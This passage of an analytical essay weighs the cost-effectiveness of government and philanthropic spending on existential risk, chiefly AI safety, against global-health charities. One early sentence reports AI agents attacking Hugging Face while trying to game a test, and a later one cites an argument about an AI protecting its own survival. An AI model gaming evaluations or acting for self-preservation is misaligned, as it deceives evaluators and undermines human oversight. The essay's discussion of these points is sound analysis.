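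Successes in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, raise the same difficulty. Researchers can measure how often a model breaks its instructions before and after a new kind of training. Suppose the rate falls by nine-tenths, and that a catastrophe would follow if a sufficiently powerful system broke its instructions on any one of 1,000 critical occasions. If each occasion is independent, the chance of catastrophe is

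1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰

where x is the rate of failure on each occasion. Cutting x from 10% to 1% leaves the chance above 99.99%. Cutting it from 0.01% to 0.001% lowers the chance from 9.5% to 1%. The same tenfold improvement is worth almost nothing in one case and 8.5 percentage points in the other. A laboratory test can't reveal how many critical occasions there will be, or whether a future system will behave in them as it did in the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game a test, so a good score may partly reflect skill at being tested.

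The incidents and successes make it harder to believe that the danger is imaginary or that research is useless. But they don't provide a figure for the risk of extinction or for how much another $1 billion would reduce it, so Greaves and MacAskill's 1% is still a matter of judgment.

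## The case for government spending with ordinary numbers

When a foundation compares an existential-risk project with bednets, the project has to save lives for about $4,000 each to match them. American government agencies will pay well over a thousand times as much to save a citizen's life, so a project can be less cost-effective than bednets and still be a good use of public money. A government can also justify the spending without counting future generations, and so avoid the extreme sacrifices that an enormous V would require.

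### How agencies price a life

Agencies do not try to say what a particular person's life is worth. They look at what people will pay for a small reduction in their own chance of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would survive who would otherwise have died. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then

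$1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers can estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people or by observing their choices. They can look at what people spend on smoke alarms, airbags and bicycle helmets, or at how much extra employers pay workers who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to rely on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

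Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. The White House office that reviews regulations tells them to use annual rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a dollar of benefit in ten years counts as 51 cents today, and a life saved in a hundred years counts for less than an 800th of one saved now. An agency that follows these rules therefore needs benefits that come soon. Some economists reject such discounting for human survival. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) sets the rate at zero in its main model and counts survival over a million years or so, but that calculation again depends on future generations.

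### $400 billion for a tenth of a percentage point

Shulman and Thornley apply these rules to a programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They expect the programme to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points (pp). Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is at least 5/9. The rest is multiplication:

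- 0.1 pp × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 pp off each American's risk of dying
- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 American lives in expectation
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost even though this calculation uses the lowest VSL and the highest discount rate, and assumes that the government pays everything at the start and the whole benefit comes at the end. Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved, so the programme is worth $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

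One of Shulman and Thornley's own checks gives a much narrower margin. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1 pp reduction is worth $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000 a year, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it is worth $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure never had a principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the mid-1990s. They are probably right, but the factor of 20 on its own makes the case look safer than it is.

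Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 pp estimate with a thought experiment rather than data. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ only in the things we are unsure about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to the evidence for it. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". Imagining these worlds clarifies what the probability means, but gives no reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000. On the cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about 0.062 pp, or 1 in 1,600, so it would not be worth its cost if the true figure were half the estimate.

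Most of the money has better support than that. Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion of spending and round it up to $400 billion. About $300 billion is for pandemics, including $122 billion for a network that would monitor waterways and waste water for new pathogens. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This still assumes that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but it doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented.

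AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the programme, and they have no comparable record to draw on. On the cautious assumptions, that part breaks even if it lowers the risk by

$10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 pp ≈ 0.0015 pp

or about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which is about 1% per decade if the risk is constant. So the $10 billion would have to prevent about one in 700 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen this decade. To beat bednets while counting only people now alive, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 3,200, which is about twenty times harder.

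### Jones's model of spending on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests a much larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI is at least as dangerous, he suggests, a similar cost might be reasonable. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

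With a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore includes the effectiveness of the spending. If s is the share of income that a society should spend on reducing the risk, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

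Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. Using what he regards as low values, Jones gets

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

About $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for the country, is 1.8% of a year's consumption. At that level, raising spending by 1% would cost $3.4 billion and reduce a 1% risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, or one in a million. That would save 340 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at $10 million each, so any further spending would cost more than it saved.

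In the baseline case of Jones's full model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model's optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range and letting the risk vary from zero to 2%. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs, and was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

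Jones gives a simple condition for spending nothing. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T the number of years before the danger arrives, and W the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The best amount to spend is zero if

ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the money were a fifth as effective, or the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would fall below one.

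But the recommended percentages do not fit the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, while according to W, removing all the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year. The table compares cost and benefit in four of Jones's cases. It uses his assumption that consumption equals GDP and his value of about 120 years of consumption for the life of a middle-aged American ten years from now.

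| Case | Spending each year | Total cost | Fall in risk | Value of that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 years of GDP | 0.33 pp | 0.4 years of GDP |
| Half the baseline risk | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.11 pp | 0.1 |
| Twice the baseline risk | 23.2% | 2.3 | 0.80 pp | 1.0 |
| Future people count as much again as two more present generations | 29.5% | 3.0 | 0.44 pp | 1.6 |

In every case the supposedly optimal spending costs more than it is worth. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, since the model measures income and spending over the whole ten years but the value of a life in single years. If both are measured in single years, T drops out of the condition, which becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. A simpler check gives the same result. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would reduce the risk by a quarter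 of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. On a rough recalculation, the best amount would also be zero in more than three-quarters of the simulated runs. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the original figures.

The short formula is still sound if 1.8% means a one-time share of a single year's consumption. Spread over ten years, that comes to $34 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley suggest for AI. But the $34 billion figure depends on an effectiveness value of 0.01, which Jones chose because it seemed plausible.

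Jones's full model assumes that spending about $31 trillion would lower the risk by 0.25 pp, while Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by 0.1 pp, which is about thirty times as much per dollar. Neither assumption is based on measurements. Jones would be right to recommend a very large programme if he used Shulman and Thornley's figure, but they would have to reject their own AI spending if they used his. The VSL matters far less, because its official range spans only a factor of about two.

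### From one person's risk to everyone's

A VSL describes what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. It can be applied to a catastrophe that would kill billions because the change in each taxpayer's own risk is small. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $1,200 per American and lower each person's risk of dying over the decade by about 1 in 1,800. That is about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often ask about. Jones's figure of $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death goes further beyond the evidence, since most people could not pay more than a year's income however much they wanted to live.

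Extinction also differs from ordinary deaths in that everyone dies together. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. Parfit thought it far worse than the deaths alone. Others might think it less bad, if only because nobody is left to grieve. A government need not settle this if it counts only what its citizens would pay to stay alive. Dying in a nuclear winter is at least as bad for the person as dying in a car crash. Shulman and Thornley suggest that it is worse, much as some agencies have recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents.

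Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calculates the value of life implied by American spending on asteroid defence. She estimates the yearly risk of an impact that would destroy the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the spending has halved it. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk by 12 in a million and save about 4,000 of 340 million Americans in expectation. The spending was at most about $3 billion, so the government paid around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

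Chevalier doesn't think the public is indifferent. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults said that NASA should not monitor asteroids or other objects that might hit the Earth, and most gave the work a high priority. She suggests that people find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against an unlikely danger, and that this will be even harder for AI. Her calculation is therefore weak evidence that Americans value their lives less when the threat is global, but it does show that a government that uses the VSL to decide spending on roads and clean air does not automatically use it for extinction risks.

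The choice of value changes how much the $10 billion for AI would have to achieve.

| Value placed on survival | Discount rate | Break-even reduction in risk for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million a life | 3% | 1 in 160,000 |
| $7 million a life | 7% | 1 in 65,000 |
| $7 million a life, Americans alive in 2025 only | 7% | 1 in 52,000 |
| $50,000 a year of healthy life | 7% | 1 in 21,000 |
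| $0.75 million a life, from asteroid spending | 7% | 1 in 7,000 |

The strictest of these tests sets a threshold about 23 times as high as the most generous one, but estimates of what AI safety spending can achieve differ by much more.

### The sum with superforecasters' figures

Both calculations assume a fairly high risk, and superforecasters think the risk is lower. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats Shulman and Thornley's method with forecasts from the 2022 existential-risk tournament. The median superforecaster gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, the expected toll would be roughly 270,000 American deaths. Cutting that risk by a hundredth would save 2,700 lives in expectation, worth about $19 billion at $7 million each. Discounted at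 3% for 28 years, that is a little over $8 billion, close to the post's figure of $8.4 billion.

The value rises in proportion to the risk, so it is easy to extend the result to other forecasts.

| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Value of removing 1% of the risk | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.73% | $8.4 billion | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2026: 0.88% | $10 billion | 1.0% |
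| AI experts, 2026: 2% | $23 billion | 0.4% |
| AI experts, 2022: 5% | $58 billion | 0.2% |

Even on the lowest forecast, $10 billion would be well spent if it prevented about one in 80 of these catastrophes. The figures are based on only a tenth of the population dying, the minimum that meets the definition, so they understate the benefit if worse outcomes are likely.

The same forecasts give less support to the larger proposals. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. At that level, optimal spending is zero under Jones's condition, even in its original form. The tournament's AI experts put the chance at 1.1%, close to Jones's baseline.

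Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 pp reduction may also be unachievable. Superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 0.01% chance of extinction from all causes by then. The chance of an event that kills 5 billion people lies between the two, so a reduction of 0.1 pp could be anywhere from an eighth of the whole risk to ten times as large as it. Someone who trusts these forecasters can still support the programme for its effect on smaller disasters, but not for the reason that Shulman and Thornley give.

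### Whether more money would buy more safety

In Jones's model, a society can buy any amount of mitigation. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about his paper, asks how much risk reduction a dollar is supposed to buy. Like one of Thornley's readers, the commenter worries that safety work can do harm, and would be very concerned if a government spent $100 billion a year on it. A large, sudden increase in funding would probably go to projects that nobody had time to assess.

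The Covid comparison does not address this worry. The 4% of GDP was output that people gave up by staying at home, so the country did not have to find researchers, laboratories or useful projects for it. The closest equivalent for AI would be to slow its development and accept the lost growth. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, so it is hard to decide how much to spend on safety separately from how fast to build. He estimates that AI investment was then about 1% of American GDP, the same share that Jones wants for mitigation.

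The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, thinks a drastic slowdown is the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI. He predicts that it will not happen because AI is too valuable economically. This political prediction does not show that a slowdown would fail a cost-benefit test. Gans adds that an AI would have no reason to kill people who find it too useful to switch off. That argument applies only to an AI that acts to protect its own survival, and it leaves out people misusing AI, which Gans considers a serious danger.

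None of this counts much against spending $1 billion a year. A government could pay for better tests of new models, train more researchers and stop funding whatever proved useless. The last of several hundred billion dollars would be much harder to spend well, and the average return is a poor guide to what that money would achieve. Jones seems comfortable with a smaller figure than his model produces. In his slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, and he leaves open whether the money should go to safety research, slowing development or shifting towards narrow uses such as medicine.

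### What living people would lose by waiting

A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. In a 2024 paper, Jones examined that trade-off by calculating how large a risk of AI killing everyone a society should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds as much well-being as the last (economists call this log utility), people should accept a 33% risk. If the value of extra income falls faster, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because richer people gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption.

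Jones finds that if medical advances from AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people should accept a risk of around 25%. A person who would otherwise die of cancer or heart disease is trading one risk of death for another, and only the total matters. Stanford GSB's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (2024) reports his warning that the results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. They also count only the interests of people now alive, so anyone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake should accept far less risk.

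If government-funded safety research lowers the risk without slowing AI, the prospect of longer and richer lives makes survival more valuable and strengthens the case for spending. A policy that delays AI, however, would also delay those benefits, and people would die whom AI could have saved. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 1.5 million additional deaths, and would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.45 percentage points to save as many lives.

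That overstates the harm of waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a catastrophe would take about 44 years of life from the average American. If each patient saved by AI gained ten more years, the break-even would fall to about 0.1 percentage points. It would be lower still if the cures took years to reach patients, or if slower development delayed only the most dangerous systems.

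Someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% can easily imagine a delay lowering it by 0.1 percentage points, but a risk of 0.03% can't fall that far. So the level of risk matters much more for a slowdown than for a research budget. A research programme can pass the test by removing a small share of a small risk, and it leaves the benefits of AI intact.

### What governments spend now

Actual spending is far below any of these figures, although the post on the tournament forecasts says that the data are poor. It cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020. For comparison, the United States spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research, a fiftieth of what they propose for a single year. Chevalier reported in September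 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while maintaining planetary defence, which receives about $300 million a year.

A low budget means that governments are far from running out of the most promising projects. It does not prove that the next dollar would do much good, because AI safety lacks the clear method that asteroid defence had.

Each government also has a reason to let others pay. Research that prevents a global catastrophe protects every country, but the American calculation includes only the benefits to Americans, who are about 4% of the people protected. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the United States would gain $646 billion, so the measure would be too expensive for it alone but worthwhile for a group of countries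 that shared the cost. Chevalier doubts that such a group would form easily. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and most other countries spend almost nothing, even though no country profits from leaving asteroids alone. A country could hope to profit from ignoring an agreement to slow down AI.

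## Whether ordinary numbers make it the best use of a donation or a career

Work that passes an American agency's test at $7 million per life may still be a poor use of a donation. A donor who cares equally about people everywhere can save a child in northern Nigeria for less than a thousandth of that amount. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raised this objection to Jones's paper, noting that the best charities save a life for about 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. The post's author replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who have to use their own government's benchmarks.

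### What the same money buys elsewhere

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates the average cost per life saved through grants GiveWell directed to four programmes from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination, and $5,500 for bednets. These figures include administrative costs, but GiveWell (2017) warns that its estimates do not cover every cost and benefit of a programme.

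At a round $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, existential-risk work matches that by lowering the risk of extinction by

200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 40,000

Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety is a 1 in 100,000 reduction in existential risk, which would save 80,000 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each. The table repeats the calculation for other reductions, and its last column shows the cost per life if the payoff is Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth.

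| Reduction in risk from $1 billion (Δp) | Living people saved | Cost per living person | Cost per life if V = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $125 | $0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | $0.001 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | $5,000 | $0.004 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | $0.01 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12.5 million | $10 |
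| 2 in 100 billion | 0.16 | $6.25 billion | $5,000 |

If only living people count, the answer depends mainly on the estimate of Δp. The work does better than the charities if Δp is 1 in 10,000 and worse if it is 1 in 100,000, and informed people's estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. GiveWell's estimates could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the result in most rows. If the payoff is 10¹⁶ lives, the work could be a million times less effective than it would need to be if only living people counted, and still do better than the charities. A donor who accepts that payoff hardly needs an estimate of Δp, provided she is sure the work does more good than harm.

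### Years of life

Counting lives slightly overstates the value of existential-risk work compared with the charities, because they mostly save small children, who have more years left than the average person extinction would kill. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts years instead. He assumes a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

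Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, expects its health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At that rate, $1 billion would save ten million years of healthy life. If extinction tomorrow would deprive 8 billion people of 32.5 years each, the same money would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 26,000 to save as many years.

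The date of the catastrophe matters more. Lewis assumes a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century, and most people alive now will have died of something else before the century ends. If everyone had exactly 32.5 years left, the expected loss would be about 0.4 billion years, compared with 2.5 billion from multiplying 247 billion by 1%. Two figures quoted from Lewis's model are $9,200 and $13,000 per year of life, around a hundred times the price at the best charities. Lewis thought reducing extinction risk was unlikely to be the best buy for someone who cares only about existing people, and that such a person should be suspicious if it seemed to be. He still considered it a good buy by the standards of health spending in rich countries.

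Many AI researchers today make more pessimistic assumptions than Lewis does. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls entirely within the next ten years. On the same simplified arithmetic, living people would stand to lose about 21 billion years, roughly fifty times as many as under Lewis's assumptions. If the same money still removed the same share of the risk, the cost would drop to between $180 and $250 per year of life, close to $100. Believing that dangerous AI is coming soon therefore greatly strengthens the case based on living people, although a shorter deadline may also leave researchers less time to reduce the risk.

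### Counting a few generations

Most people think future generations count for something, but few would base every decision on the interests of 10¹⁶ possible people. A donor might count people only up to her grandchildren's generation, or count everyone but give less weight to later generations. The next table is based on generations of 8 billion people, spaced 30 years apart.

| Who counts | Payoff (V) | Reduction that $1 billion must achieve |
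|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| One further generation | 16 billion | 1 in 80,000 |
| All generations, discounted by 2% a year | 18 billion | 1 in 89,000 |
| All generations, discounted by 1% a year | 31 billion | 1 in 155,000 |
| Ten further generations | 88 billion | 1 in 440,000 |

With Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk, the work matches the charities once V reaches 20 billion, which means counting everyone alive today and the next one and a half generations. That requires only ordinary concern for grandchildren and great-grandchildren. If the true reduction is 1 in 10 million, however, V has to reach 2 trillion, and the donor must give full weight to people who will live more than 7,000 years from now. To get the same result, she would have to accept most of what longtermists believe about the value of future people.

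Discounting at 2% a year keeps V at 18 billion even if humanity lasts forever. If the work reduces the risk by 1 in 100,000, a donor who discounts at 2% should choose the charities, while one who discounts at 1% should choose existential-risk work. Philosophers who reject discounting would call both rates indefensible, since a person's suffering is no less bad for happening later. But a donor could reach similar totals without discounting anyone, by expecting a constant extinction risk of 1% or 2% a year.

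All of these comparisons leave out the future people the charities make possible. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* discusses a paper by Alexandrie and Eden, who treat both bednets and extinction prevention as ways to change how many people will ever live. Suppose the 200,000 children whom $1 billion saves grow up and have children at the usual rate, and so do their descendants. The world's population would then stay larger by about 1 part in 40,000 for as long as humanity lasts. The charities would add 1/40,000 of V, while existential-risk work with a Δp of 1 in 100,000 would add 1/100,000. The charities would therefore add 2.5 times as much, whether V was 8 billion or 10¹⁶.

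That result depends on the increase lasting. Parents who expect all their children to survive may choose to have fewer, and if food or space limits the population, the extra people only bring the population to its limit slightly sooner. Anyone who uses Newberry's estimates has assumed such a limit, so the charities' contribution fades. But a donor who agrees with Thorstad that populations may never approach those limits has less reason to expect the contribution to fade. She can't assume that a large V favours existential-risk work without some view of how populations grow.

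### Whether the priority depends on longtermism

Carl Shulman, who wrote the case for government spending with Thornley, has argued that people can support much more work on existential risk without any unusual views about future generations. The argument depends on factual premises about how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost to make one less likely.

The same reasoning works for a donor who uses the charities' price for saving a life instead of the government's. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people, and saving that many through the charities would cost $400 billion. Because the world spends a few hundred million dollars a year on the problem, the first percentage point might well cost less than $400 billion. The second would probably cost more, and eventually the charities would save more lives per dollar, even if the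 earlier spending on extinction risk had been excellent.

Critics accept most of this but deny that it makes existential-risk work the top priority for someone indifferent to future people. One rough comparison from 2022 put the cost of saving a living person at $375 for AI safety and $4,500 for global health. The $375 comes from assuming that $3 billion, spent over 30 years, would remove 1% of a 10% risk:

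$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375

If the money removed only 0.05% of the risk, the cost would be $7,500 and the ranking would reverse. Cost estimates for biosecurity vary even more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that $250 billion would cut biological risk by 1%. If that risk is 3%, as Ord estimates, the cost is about $104,000 per living person saved. The comparison used $1,000, on the grounds that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate was deliberately cautious and that the work would also prevent smaller pandemics.

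Another figure people cite, $125 to $1,250 per life, began as a proposal that funders should pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. As one reader noted, this is a price funders might be willing to pay. It doesn't show a donor whether anyone can reduce the risk for that money.

Leaving out future people also changes which projects look best. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would be more than 60% as bad as extinction, so preventing it would deserve about as much attention as preventing extinction. A donor who counts animals might prefer to help farm animals, since the estimated cost of doing as much good as saving a human life that way was $450 in the same comparison. She might even be unsure whether human extinction would be bad on balance, since it would end factory farming.

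Shulman is right that governments should spend more on reducing existential risk even if only living people count. But his critics are right that, on that basis, it is too close to call whether this work does more good than the best charities, and that a pitch that begins "this could kill you and everyone you know" can't by itself show that it does. Moderate concern for the next few generations is enough to rank existential risk work higher if one accepts a Δp of around 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion, but that is a large assumption.

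### How the funders explain their grants

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has decided to spend heavily on both AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In July, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

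It offers two main reasons for spending faster on AI. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years, and new donors may soon bring large sums that only a bigger field could use well. *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* argues that philanthropists should pay for the work because markets neglect it, competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and governments have been slow to respond. Markets neglect it because the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are shared by everyone.

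These are good reasons to think that useful work remains undone. But a donor can't tell from them how much risk the next million dollars would remove, and neither announcement gives a figure for that. We can still calculate how much risk a grant would have to remove to match the charities, counting only people alive today and assuming $5,000 per life saved.

| Recipient | Amount | Break-even reduction in extinction risk |
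|---|---|---|
| An institute to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety | $10 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Redwood Research, over two years | $70 million | 1 in 570,000 |
| Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation | $160 million | 1 in 250,000 |

If the risk from AI is 10%, Resolution would have to prevent one in 25,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Most people have no intuition for whether that is a lot to ask of a well-funded research group. It sounds modest, but so would one in 2,500, which is ten times as high.

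*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* defends small, speculative grants as "hits-based giving", in which most grants achieve little and an occasional great success makes up for the rest. The fund replaces one that has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. To match the charities when counting only people alive today, those grants together would need to have lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1.1 million, and a single successful grant could have achieved that. But for years it is hard to tell whether a portfolio will ever produce a great success.

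Funders can meanwhile point to growth in the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This is strong evidence that money can create researchers, but no trial can measure how much they reduce the risk of extinction. By contrast, one of the health programmes that Coefficient Giving supports through GiveWell gives infants an antibiotic that cut child mortality by about 14% in a large randomised trial.

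Berger writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that years of unexpectedly fast progress in AI have changed his outlook. Fast progress is mostly relevant to the work's importance. As for tractability, he writes that more capable models have made safety experiments easier, so that shortages of funding and talent now limit the work more than a shortage of useful research directions.

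The new money may also make further donations less valuable. If each doubling of annual spending buys the same reduction in risk, going from $168 million to $1 billion cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a sixth. The value of an extra dollar to GiveWell has fallen too, but by less. GiveWell has lowered its minimum standard from 8 to 6 on its own scale, so saving the next life may cost about a third more. Coefficient Giving says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, so a small donor who can find good projects it has no time to assess may do better than these averages suggest. The Transformative AI Fund hopes to support such projects, with grants mostly below $150,000.

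A funder that counted 10¹⁶ future lives in full and chose the cause with the higher expected value would have little reason to give $1 billion to each. Open Philanthropy used to judge longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of a long and good future, and health grants by how many years of healthy life they would add. Berger says the organisation tries to equalise the return on the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them, but still has to divide its budget between worldviews without a common measure to settle the choice.

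Worldview diversification means dividing money among moral outlooks that each seem reasonable, so that the one with the largest numbers doesn't get all of it. A donor with $10,000 who is torn between longtermism and concern for people now alive might give $5,000 to each, and the half for people now alive would save about one life in expectation. If she ranked the options by expected value and gave any real weight to longtermism with a payoff of 10¹⁶, she would give all $10,000 to existential risk. Diversification is therefore another way of giving up premise 4, and she needs a separate reason to prefer an even split to a 90–10 split. Berger considers diversification a modest point in favour of GiveWell's grants. A colleague who shares responsibility for the health portfolio thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for it.

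### Forty years of work

Someone considering a career in existential-risk work can compare it with working elsewhere and donating money. Giving $10,000 a year to GiveWell's charities for 40 years saves about 80 people. Counting only people alive today, the career would match that if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 100 million. For someone who could give $100,000 a year, it would have to lower the probability by 1 in 10 million.

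Most published estimates for AI safety are far above these thresholds, but they differ enormously. The table converts them into donations at $5,000 per life or $100 per year of life.

| Source | Effect of one researcher | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low | 830 years of life | $83,000 |
| The same, median | 5 million years of life | $500 million |
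| The 2015 chain of estimates, with newer inputs | Between 1 in 670,000 and 1 in 83,000 off the risk | $60 million to $480 million |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 49 in a million off the risk | about $2 billion |

The low estimate assumes that 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, while the median estimate assumes that 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. The low estimate covers 20 years of work, so anyone able to give more than about $4,150 a year over that time would do more good by donating. On the median estimate, hardly anyone could earn enough to do more good by donating.

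*Microdooms* calls its own models extremely naive. One of them supposes that 100,000 people could remove 20 percentage points of risk and that each addition to the field helps less than the last. With 350 people already at work, a logarithmic formula reproduces the published figure:

20% × (ln 351 − ln 350) ÷ ln 100,000 ≈ 49 in a million

The same formula implies that those first 350 people have already removed about ten percentage points of risk, which nobody has shown. With 2,500 people working on the problem, a newcomer's share falls to 7 in a million.

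*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that an early-career researcher's work is worth a few million dollars a year in donations, using inputs its author thought were very conservative. The author now endorses the estimate only as a demonstration of what a set of AI-sceptical assumptions implies, and the result is very sensitive to inputs that nobody knows.

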